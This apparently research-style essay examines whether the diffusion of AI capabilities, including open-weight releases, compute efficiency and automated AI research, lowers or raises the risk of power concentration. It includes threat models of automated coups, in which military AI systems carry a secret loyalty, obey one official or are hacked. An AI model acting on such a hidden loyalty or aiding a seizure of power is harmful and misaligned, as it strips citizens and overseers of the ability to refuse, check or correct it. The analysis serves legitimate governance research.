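# Whether the spread of AI capability dilutes or multiplies the risk of concentrated power

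## The question, the actors and the terms

In an AI-driven concentration of power, a few people would use their control of AI systems that do the work of very many others to take political, economic or military power and hold it without effective checks. Capability diffusion occurs when more actors gain a capability that only the leading AI developers had. Researchers disagree about how diffusion affects the risk of concentration. If capable AI becomes cheap and common, it may prevent anyone from getting far enough ahead to dominate the rest, or it may give more people the means to try.

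The release of one model in autumn 2026 offers evidence for both sides. In October Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. On November 4 it put the model's weights (the numerical parameters set during training) on the sharing site Hugging Face, which let others run the model independently of Moonshot, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the model with its American rivals on an index that places models of different years on one scale. On the day its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which the American company Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Five days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which by December 3 led Kimi by 368 points to 337.

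On the first view, the 64 days matter most. Some months after a closed model appears, a downloadable one can do the same things, and any state, company or organised group with enough servers can then have that ability without the first developer's permission. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI, reports that the same thing happened earlier, when Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024 and when DeepSeek V3, from another Chinese developer, matched GPT-4o that December. A downloaded model remains just as good at writing software or sorting a ministry's files after a better one appears elsewhere. Many actors therefore gain the capability, and the leader has only a few months to exploit being the only one with it.

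The second view starts from the scores of December 3. Power is relative, so an old model is worth little to someone whose opponents have a new one, and the leaders may be starting to pull away faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews in autumn 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded that the company had made roughly two years of progress at the historical rate in one year, and that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes new obstacles for followers, including tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips and stronger defences against copying, and suggests that Chinese models could slip to as much as nine months behind. The leaders also have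 reasons to keep their methods secret. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended heavy cuts to METR's published report, partly on the ground that the details could show others how to go faster. If all this continues, the capability that spreads will matter less and less.

Part of the disagreement is about how AI will develop. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, takes seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems in a rapid loop and the first developer to start the loop gets further and further ahead. It also describes developments that would help those behind. The loop might never start or might fizzle out, and progress might come to depend less on expensive training and more on computation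 at the time of use, which more firms could afford.

Both views are about who will have capable AI. Whether wider access would make power less concentrated or enable more people to concentrate it is a separate question. Suppose fifty governments and several hundred firms run models a few months old. They might keep one another in check, and 80,000 Hours therefore lists sharing the best capabilities widely, where it is safe, as a possible remedy. But a small group within any of those governments or firms might also use AI to take control. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that government oversight of AI companies may make it harder for a company to grab power but easier for officials to do so.

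Equal access to AI does not guarantee equal power either. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. The paper distinguishes unequal access to models and hardware from unequal advantage, where an actor gains more from AI because of something else it has. For example, a government can combine AI with a security apparatus that its citizens lack, and a developer can let everyone use its systems and still capture almost all the profit.

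### Models and computing power

The frontier is the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The released frontier counts only the models that outsiders can use. The internal frontier is the most capable models that developers hold, including those they have not released or have restricted to chosen users. For example, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations working in those fields must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic also had models that the public could not use at all. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on information about several of them, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most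 informative. The 64 days in the Kimi comparison are therefore measured from the released frontier. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

An open-weight model has trained parameters, called weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. Users reach a closed model only through its developer, who can refuse a request, watch for misuse or close an account. A developer that publishes weights gives up those controls over copies others run on their own machines.

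Compute is the computing power that developers and users need to train models, run experiments, and run finished models. Compute used to run finished models is called run-time compute. Someone who downloads a model for free still needs machines to run it, and many more to run thousands of copies at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, for example, describes the company's model as "3T-class", meaning about three trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill about three terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary personal computer has. Distillation, one way followers catch up, means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

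### The actors

A mid-tier actor is a state, firm or faction that can obtain and run near-frontier models but cannot train at the frontier. The category is wide, and its members want very different things from AI:

- A smaller state such as Portugal could run a downloaded model in a national data centre for its tax office, police and armed forces, though no company there trains models that rival Anthropic's.
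- A second-rank firm might adapt a downloaded model and sell the result to banks and hospitals. It has engineers and customers but could not pay for a frontier training run.
- A security service, such as the intelligence branch of an interior ministry, might set a model to read intercepted messages and informers' reports. It belongs to a state but may have secrets, a budget and ambitions of its own.
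- An armed faction might be a militia, a breakaway army unit or a force like Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary that went to war with the national army in 2023. It would count as mid-tier only if it could find servers, electricity and people to operate them.

China's leading developers fit this category badly. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, may trail the American leaders, but they train their own large models, and Moonshot claims to match or come close to the strongest closed models on some coding tests, or even to beat them. They matter here mainly as suppliers. The Portuguese ministry and the militia can have a near-frontier model because someone with far greater resources has trained one and given it away. The supplier decides when to release a model and, to a degree, what it can do. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and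 says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights. A decision in Beijing to stop publishing models, or to publish weaker ones, would change the position of mid-tier actors across the world. The Chinese state is a great power and a possible contender for the lead, so it would be misleading to group it with the smaller states that download its companies' models.

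A would-be concentrator is a person or small group that would use AI to take or entrench power without lawful checks. The term refers to an actor's intention, while "mid-tier" refers to its position, so the two categories overlap only in part. The head of a frontier developer, the president of a superpower or a colonel in a small country with a downloaded model could all be would-be concentrators. Most mid-tier actors are not plotting a coup and are unlikely to do so, but diffusion gives capable AI to whoever controls them and changes what the few who are plotting can do.

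The later stages are the period in which AI does much of the work, first in AI research and then in the economy, the state and the military. The Indian Express reports that METR found people still in control of Anthropic's research in October 2026, with AI speeding it up largely as an assistant. Based on those findings, the first part of this period may be close.

These stages matter because people who want power have always needed other people. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Each of those people could refuse, leak or resign. Stead and Hobbs point out that rulers have likewise relied on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them. A ruler whose army and administration consisted largely of obedient AI systems would depend much less on such people, and a strike or a mutiny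 would have less force.

### The world and the single country

Global dominance means that one actor holds decisive power over all others in the world. A local seizure of power is a coup, or the entrenchment of a ruler or faction, inside one country or territory. The difference is like that between dominating a football league and taking over one of its clubs. A club that wants to dominate the league for good must be able to beat every other club, season after season. A treasurer who wants to take over a single club needs only the bank passwords, new locks on the office and a committee too slow to stop him, and his success depends little on how well the team plays against other clubs.

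AI could lead to either result, by different routes. For global dominance, 80,000 Hours describes what it calls outgrowing the world. A developer or country gains a monopoly on the best AI, uses it to grow faster than everyone else and, if it can keep this up long enough, ends up with more than 99% of the world's resources. No country today earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%, so any of them would start far from that share. The route also depends on the monopoly, which diffusion would weaken by giving rivals comparable models.

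A group can seize power in one country without a monopoly on advanced AI. 80,000 Hours outlines automated coups, also the subject of a report by the research organisation Forethought, in which a small group gains control of enough military AI to take over a state. The systems might have been built to obey one official instead of the law, they might have a secret loyalty, behaving as intended while serving someone else, or the group might hack them. 80,000 Hours adds that a few battalions have sometimes seized power without any technological advantage, by persuading other forces not to intervene. The plotters need an advantage only over the soldiers, judges and citizens of one country at one moment, and a model well short of the frontier might supply it if those opponents have nothing better. The spread of capability may therefore lower the risk of global dominance while raising the risk of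 local seizures.

One of these dangers can still lead to the other. A coup in the country that leads in AI would hand the lead to the plotters, and 80,000 Hours treats the capture of one institution as a possible step towards deciding everything. A coup in a small country could disempower its inhabitants just as completely, but it would not give the plotters that lead. It might not even count as extreme concentration under Stead and Hobbs's definition, which requires that AI let a small group severely disempower a majority of people in a way that nobody can contest or reverse.

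### Time lag and capability gap

People who say that one model is "behind" another may mean a time lag or a capability gap. The time lag is how many months earlier the frontier reached the follower's current level. The capability gap is how much more the leader's models can do than the follower's at the same moment.

A follower's lag in time can stay the same while its gap in capability grows. Two trains running ten minutes apart on the same line are 10 kilometres apart at 60 kilometres an hour and 20 kilometres apart at 120. If F(t) is the level of the frontier at time t and L is the follower's lag, the gap is F(t) − F(t − L). When the frontier rises at a steady rate r, the gap is r × L, so doubling the rate of progress doubles the gap if the lag stays the same. One person can therefore say that followers are keeping up and another that they are losing ground, and both can be reading the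 figures correctly.

The two measures also behave differently from day to day. Kimi's lag grew from 64 days on November 4 to 93 on December 3 because 29 days had passed, though neither Kimi nor the older Claude model had changed. The gap moves when somebody releases a stronger model. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gave an example of why a short lag is a poor guide to the distance to the leader. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, scored 51 on a capability index, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already stood at 60. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, therefore reports both a lag in months and a gap in points.

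Gaps between models can be compared across indexes when they are measured in months, but not when they are measured in points. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about 8% below Claude Fable 5.2 on the index that Raschka used. On another, recently revised index, Tom's Hardware reports 47 points for Kimi and 65 for Claude, a difference of about 28%. Neither percentage measures power. A model that far behind might handle a tax office's paperwork as well as the leading model does, but fail in an attack on a computer network whose defenders use the leading model.

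## How falling costs lift followers and leaders together

Training an AI model of a given quality gets cheaper every year. The cost of training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) start from this example and build a formal model of how falling costs affect actors with large and small budgets. They find that both gain, because more actors can afford what only the leaders could before, and the leaders get better models for the same money.

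Pilz and colleagues applied to compute spending an argument that was first made about data. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked whether algorithms that learn from less data would erode the advantage of the companies with the most data. They wrote a system's performance as a function f(d) of the quantity of data d. An improvement in efficiency makes any dataset as useful as a larger one, so performance becomes f(g(d)), where g(d) is greater than d. Anyone can then reach the old performance with less data, but anyone with a large dataset also gets a better system than before. Tucker and colleagues concluded that the intuition that efficiency levels competition was only partly right.

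### From money to performance

The framework has two steps. A developer invests i dollars and gets a compute budget of b operations, at a rate that depends on the price of hardware: b = f_h(i). Training then turns those operations into performance, at a rate that depends on the quality of the algorithms: p = f_a(b). Together they give

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Capability is what the model can do in the world, and it may appear abruptly as performance rises. Both rise over time because chips get cheaper and algorithms improve.

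A developer who spends the same sum this year and next will get a better model next year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. A developer who wants only this year's performance will be able to get it for less next year, which is the access effect. The two effects always occur together because, on a graph of performance against investment, the whole curve moves up and to the left over time. If everyone is on the same curve, whoever spends more also has the better model at every date.

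These results are unsurprising if more compute always helps and everybody has the same algorithms and chip prices. Pilz and colleagues present their curves as conceptual and make no claim about the slopes. How much we can learn about power from the framework depends on the size of the effects and whether its assumptions hold.

They illustrate it with three actors and a Capability X, which appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. A large investor spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary actor, such as a company that builds AI into its products, spends a moderate amount, and an individual spends very little. At the start, none of them can train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so first, then the secondary actor, and eventually the individual. By that time, the large investor has much better models, perhaps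 with a Capability Y that nobody else has.

Waiting times can be very uneven. Suppose the large investor spends $1 billion on a training run, the secondary actor $100 million and the individual $10,000, and efficiency improves sixfold a year. After the large investor first trains a model with Capability X, the secondary actor has to wait about 15 months for the tenfold improvement it needs. The individual needs a 100,000-fold improvement, which takes nearly six and a half years.

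### What happens when spending grows

Pilz and colleagues begin by holding each actor's spending constant, but developers have raised theirs quickly. A second illustrative calculation allows for this. Efficiency again improves 6x a year and the leader spends ten times what the follower spends, but both now raise their spending 3x a year. Spending multiplied by efficiency, which determines performance, therefore grows 18x a year for each of them. The follower's lag L is the time the leader took to achieve its last tenfold increase:

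18^L = 10, so L = ln 10 / ln 18 ≈ 0.80 years, or about 9.6 months.

The lag stays at 9.6 months as long as both keep raising their spending at this pace. It is shorter than the 15 months in the earlier example because spending is growing faster, but the leader still spends ten times as much as the follower. If both stopped raising their spending, the lag would lengthen towards 15 months, even though the ratio between their spending had not changed.

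The result is different if only the leader raises its spending. The follower then advances 6x a year while the leader advances 18x, and after t years the lag is

L(t) = (ln 10 + t × ln 3) / ln 18.

The follower's lag grows by ln 3 / ln 18, or about 0.38 years, every year. After three years the follower is about 23 months behind, and the leader is spending 270 times as much. The follower still gains every capability the leader had earlier, but after a growing delay. Capability can therefore spread while the lead widens.

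Reality probably lies between these cases. If the follower doubled its spending each year while the leader tripled its own, the lag would grow by about 1.7 months a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. A follower with money could therefore find compute elsewhere. But OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

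### How fast efficiency and spending grow

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Training costs have risen 3.5x a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 1.49x a year since 2023. Together these multiply to about 5.2x, so most of the growth in compute has come from higher spending rather than cheaper chips. That favours developers who can keep raising money. This pace may not last, because training runs have also been getting longer, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months by 2027, beyond which a longer run makes little economic sense. Developers would then have to buy more chips to keep up the pace.

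Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. The sixfold figure in the examples comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with training compute when the algorithms and data stay the same. They then attributed any improvement at the frontier that compute could not explain to better software. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls 6x a year, but the three families gave results from 1x to 50x. Their scale also offers a rough check on the calculation above. A tenfold advantage in compute was worth six to ten months of frontier progress, depending on the family.

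Other estimates vary just as widely. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, rebuilt older training methods, compared them with newer ones and estimated about 2.1x a year between 2012 and 2023. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, pooled four earlier estimates that differ by an order of magnitude and got about 2.5x, giving most weight to the cost of running models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published figures and gives a best guess of 10x, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x.

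MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the highest figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures the access effect directly, by tracking the least compute any developer had used to reach a given score. The median result was 16x a year and a weighted average gave 60x. For the following year, MIRI expected about 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. These figures may overstate followers' progress, because developers can tune a model to do well on tests without making it equally good at real work. Followers can also save compute through distillation, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate.

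The table repeats the illustrative calculation for several rates of efficiency growth. In every row, the leader starts out spending ten times as much as the follower and triples its spending each year.

| Efficiency growth per year | Lag if both raise spending 3x a year | Yearly growth of the lag if only the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 15.4 months | 7.4 months |
| 6x | 9.6 months | 4.6 months |
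| 10x | 8.1 months | 3.9 months |
| 50x | 5.5 months | 2.6 months |

The uncertainty about efficiency changes the lag by a factor of almost three, but at every rate the lag is stable if the leader's and followers' spending grow at the same rate, and lengthens if the leader's grows faster. How long followers can keep paying may therefore be a more important unknown for the balance between them than efficiency.

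### Ceilings, contests and thresholds

The value of a lead depends on the task. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. After a leader reaches that ceiling, the access effect continues to bring others up to the same level.

Parts of surveillance plausibly have a performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues cite a face-recognition test on visa photographs in which the error rate had already fallen to one in 1,000. Once a system recognises almost everyone, a police ministry with an older model can identify a demonstrator about as well as a ministry with the newest. Further improvement may still matter. If a system checks a million faces a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, officers have 1,000 mistakes to sort out, so a more accurate system would help them. Tucker and colleagues observe that a small gain near the ceiling can be worth more to an actor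 with plenty of data than a large gain at a lower level is to an actor with little. It is also far from clear that there is a ceiling on harder work, such as judging from thousands of private messages who is about to organise a strike.

Even with equally capable models, some users would gain more than others because they have more of the other resources needed to benefit from them. Stead and Hobbs call this unequal advantage, and Tucker and colleagues call the other resources complements. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a system that makes users 5% more active, which earns more for a company with more users. For a ruler, the complements are cameras, identity records and officers to make arrests. A ceiling on how well surveillance can perform could therefore make governments more equal to one another while still strengthening each of them against its own citizens.

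Cyber conflict is closer to what Pilz and colleagues call zero-sum competition, in which all the value comes from doing better than the opponent and a slight advantage can bring most of the reward. If a defender's model finds a flaw a day before the attacker's does, the defender can repair it and the attacker gains nothing, even if the two models are almost equally good. A state a few months behind might therefore lose most of its contests with the leader. That weakens the hope that many near-frontier states could restrain a dominant one.

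In a struggle for power within one country, the opponent is rarely a frontier developer, so a security service trying to break into judges' phones may succeed with a model weaker than Anthropic's. The better model also does not always win, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed, while a defender has to both find flaws and install fixes. Tucker and colleagues say the net effect on misuse depends on the balance between attack and defence and on how quickly people adopt protections. Pilz and colleagues doubt that in some fields, such as biology, even a much better model could protect people from a weaker one.

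Other means of power have a threshold below which a system is of little use. A program that flies armed drones but loses track of its targets every few minutes still needs human pilots. A somewhat better program might replace those pilots, who could refuse an order. Whoever crosses the threshold first has a temporary monopoly, which in the example lasts 9.6 months before a follower with a tenth of the budget can train an equivalent program. The leader could use those months to gain a lasting advantage, which is the danger for global dominance. The danger of local seizures of power begins when the monopoly ends and many commanders can have the same program.

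The leader's monopoly on a new frontier capability also gives time to build defences before the capability becomes widely available. This helps only if the leader notices the capability and tells those who need to prepare, so Pilz and colleagues want governments to require leading developers to test their models and share what they find. They also caution that most thresholds are gradual. A defence ministry may see no clear moment when pilots become unnecessary, and may start to prepare late.

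### Unequal access to better methods

Pilz and colleagues first assume that every actor benefits from each advance in efficiency. They later drop this assumption because leading developers discover many advances themselves and have reasons to keep them secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. More recently, Anthropic showed the same caution when it made cuts to METR's report on its research. Secret methods reach others through leaks, staff who change employers or independent rediscovery. Companies that design their own chips can also get cheaper compute. The leader then has a higher f_a and f_h in the formula than the follower, and the lag is longer than the difference in spending alone would produce.

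Publishing every method might not give all developers the same benefit. Gundlach and colleagues found that some innovations help more the more compute a developer uses. They trained small versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and of the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Measured on a logarithmic scale, they attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help more at larger scale, so a small developer who adopted them on the same day as a large one would have gained much less.

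This finding is a more serious challenge to the levelling view than secrecy is, because leaks cannot overcome it, but it rests on a long extrapolation. The largest models tested had about 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects in its review that the results are extrapolated to about five orders of magnitude more compute than the researchers tested. Epoch AI also attributes much of recent progress to better training data rather than to algorithms. Well-funded developers can spend billions on data that a follower cannot obtain by reading a paper, although the follower can generate some of its own with a stronger model.

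### Models that followers did not train

The least realistic of the starting assumptions is that actors have only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues list the exceptions: a developer may sell access to its model, publish the weights or lose them to a thief. Distillation is a partial exception. Many mid-tier actors will never train a large model at all. For them the formula needs another term. If p_R is the performance of the best model they can download, then what they have is

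the larger of f_a(f_h(i)) and p_R.

For the Portuguese tax office that downloads Kimi, i is close to zero and only p_R matters. On the day Kimi's weights were released, its lag was much shorter than any in the table, and the tax office had paid nothing towards its training. The access effect normally gives actors access one after another, in order of their budgets. When weights are published, ministries, small firms and militias can all start using the model on the same day, provided they can find machines to run it, and the preparation window is no longer than the supplier's own lag.

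The framework still applies to the suppliers. Moonshot and DeepSeek have to pay for their training runs, and if their spending grows more slowly than the American leaders', p_R will fall further behind, and so will everyone who relies on downloads. If a supplier stopped publishing its models, few of its users could afford to train a replacement, and their lag would grow by a year every year.

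## Whether automated AI research widens the lead

In the framework of Pilz and colleagues, efficiency improves at a given rate and every actor eventually benefits. This may no longer hold once AI does much of the research behind these improvements. A leading developer would then use its best model to build the next one, which would be even better at building its successor, while a follower would have to do the same work with an older model. The gap in capability could therefore widen even if followers stayed the same length of time behind, which is the strongest argument that diffusion will matter less in the later stages.

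### How a fixed lag can hide a growing gap

If a follower's algorithms are always four months behind the leader's and efficiency improves sixfold a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, the follower needs 6^(4/12), or about 1.8, times as much compute as the leader for the same result. If automated research raised the pace to sixfold a month, the follower would need 6^4, or about 1,300, times as much. These calculations are not forecasts, and nobody has observed progress at sixfold a month.

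Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate from Epoch AI's data that a model gains about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. At that rate, a factor of 1.8 in efficiency is worth about 4 points and a factor of 1,300 about 47, so capability grows far more slowly than efficiency. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The follower's gap would therefore grow from a quarter of the distance between those two models to about three times that distance, even though its lag in time stayed the same. This assumes that the relation holds well beyond the range of the data.

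### When each doubling comes sooner

Whether research could speed up that much depends on two opposing effects. Better AI supplies more research labour, but the remaining improvements become harder to find. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) studies the case where AI does all the research and the amount of hardware stays fixed.

Eth and Davidson's toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in 1.5 months, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Taken literally,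 the model then implies infinite efficiency after eight months. In practice, physical limits would slow progress at some point, but Eth and Davidson are very unsure how far away those limits are.

The general condition uses a number r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r stays constant, each doubling of software needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes

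2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. When r is greater than 1, this factor is less than 1 and progress accelerates. When r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same threshold by writing research effort as the efficiency of AI multiplied by a constant stock of compute. A growing stock of compute would speed things up further.

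Researchers can estimate r today by comparing the growth of human research effort with the improvement in software, and their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition that gives a median of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Other estimates include 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under constraints. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, conclude that r is around 1 and possibly slightly higher. They put the chance that software improvements alone would keep progress accelerating at about 50%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

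The difference is very large for a follower. The table applies the formula above to an example. The leader automates all its research on day 0, and its first doubling takes 30 days, near the fast end of Eth and Davidson's rough guess of a month or two. The follower has the same hardware, automates its research 120 days later, and then progresses along the same curve.

| Returns to research (r) | Leader's software advantage on day 120 | On day 240 | On day 360 |
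|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.6x | 2.9x | 2.1x |
| 1.0 | 16x | 16x | 16x |
| 1.2 | 31x | about 7,600x | no finite value |

The lag is 120 days in every cell. With r at 0.7, the leader has a considerable advantage when the follower automates, but loses most of it over the following months. A fizzle might therefore still give the leader a short period in which to do something drastic. With r at 1.2, a central estimate that Davidson and colleagues cite, the advantage soon becomes enormous. After about five and a half months, the leader's pace would reach sixfold per month. The 7,600 is not a reliable prediction, because r would have to stay at 1.2 for almost 18 doublings, and it must fall eventually.

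### Evidence from inside the developers

The most direct public measure of how much research AI already does comes from Anthropic. The company rates its work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human. At AL4 the AI "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of research and development at this level rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

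Anthropic reports all these figures about itself, and it built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index also measures a share of the work rather than the speed of research. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. People may also limit the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude was producing so much code.

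OpenAI's figures also show a rapid rise in its researchers' use of coding agents. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI and software, describes a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on these agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. His best guess is that the steepest part of the rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers were using that model while outsiders still had older ones. The spending indicates how much researchers use the agents but doesn't show what they achieve with them.

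Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities: how much efficiency improves with more research, how much research increases with more capable AI, and how much capability increases with better efficiency. If the product is greater than 1, progress can accelerate even when the supply of human researchers and compute is fixed. They set the first quantity to 1 because they take both efficiency and research input to be growing about threefold a year. The third is the 6.5 points mentioned above. With these values, the loop sustains itself if one extra point of capability raises research productivity by at least 15%.

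To estimate how close developers are to that threshold, the economists used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16 points earlier, had produced no gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The threshold is 15% per point, which would have produced a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated their gains, so the true figure may be even lower, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

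The result is sensitive to its inputs. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and no other change, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining if the staff's estimate were right. A faster increase in research input would raise the threshold again, and there are signs of one. According to OpenAI, the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

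METR's later assessment of Anthropic found about two years of progress in one year. This is compatible with a loop that cannot yet sustain itself, because progress can double in speed when a company adds AI, staff and chips together. If efficiency had also improved at twice its historical pace, 36-fold a year instead of sixfold, a four-month lag would mean a 3.3-fold gap in efficiency instead of a 1.8-fold one. That gap is appreciably wider, but still far below 1,300-fold.

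### Bottlenecks for the leader

Automated AI researchers would need computers to test ideas as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million automated researchers with the same machines might spend much of their time waiting for results. Training a new generation of models also takes months. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the computation needed for both experiments and training runs, so the same hardware could test more ideas and finish training sooner. They accept that these limits would slow progress but think it could still accelerate.

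The data cannot settle whether automated AI research widens the lead. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree so much because the empirical work has relied on flawed data and models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results, though they note that this would be expensive.

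Compute may also limit the value of a good algorithm, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some advances help most at large scale. As an extreme illustration, Cunningham and colleagues set capability equal to min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is greater than T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute. A compute shortage would therefore slow the leader but not necessarily help others catch up, because the developer with the most compute could still run the most experiments.

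Diminishing returns help followers more, as the first row of the table shows. They could set in after an initial spurt if AI can improve only part of the process. For example, if AI could make half the steps in training, measured by cost, almost free but could not improve the rest, the total cost would fall by about half and then stop falling. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad progress. AI might improve rapidly in software and mathematics, where it can check its answers quickly, and much more slowly at messier work. A leader might then have a dangerous advantage in hacking well before it could run factories better than anyone else.

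AI can also speed up its own progress by improving chip design and production. Davidson and colleagues estimate a chance of about 65% that AI designing better chips would be enough by itself to keep progress accelerating, about 80% for AI and robots building more chips, and about 90% for these two loops combined with the software loop. By these estimates, the chip loops are more likely to accelerate than the software loop, but they are harder for one developer to keep to itself. The software loop could run inside one company's data centres, largely out of sight. Chip design and production involve companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so a leader would need their cooperation and might have to stop them from supplying its rivals.

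Newer work gives less reason to expect bottlenecks to prevent explosive growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, or growth without limit, within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation advances fast enough. But six years would also give other developers a long time to automate their own research.

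### Followers, leaks and pauses

Followers will also use AI for research, and a downloadable model with good research skills could shorten the leader's monopoly on automated research from months to weeks. Even with equal software, followers would not match the leader's research effort, because the number of AI researchers they could run would depend on their run-time compute. Most mid-tier actors would not be in this race, because they rely on suppliers such as Moonshot.

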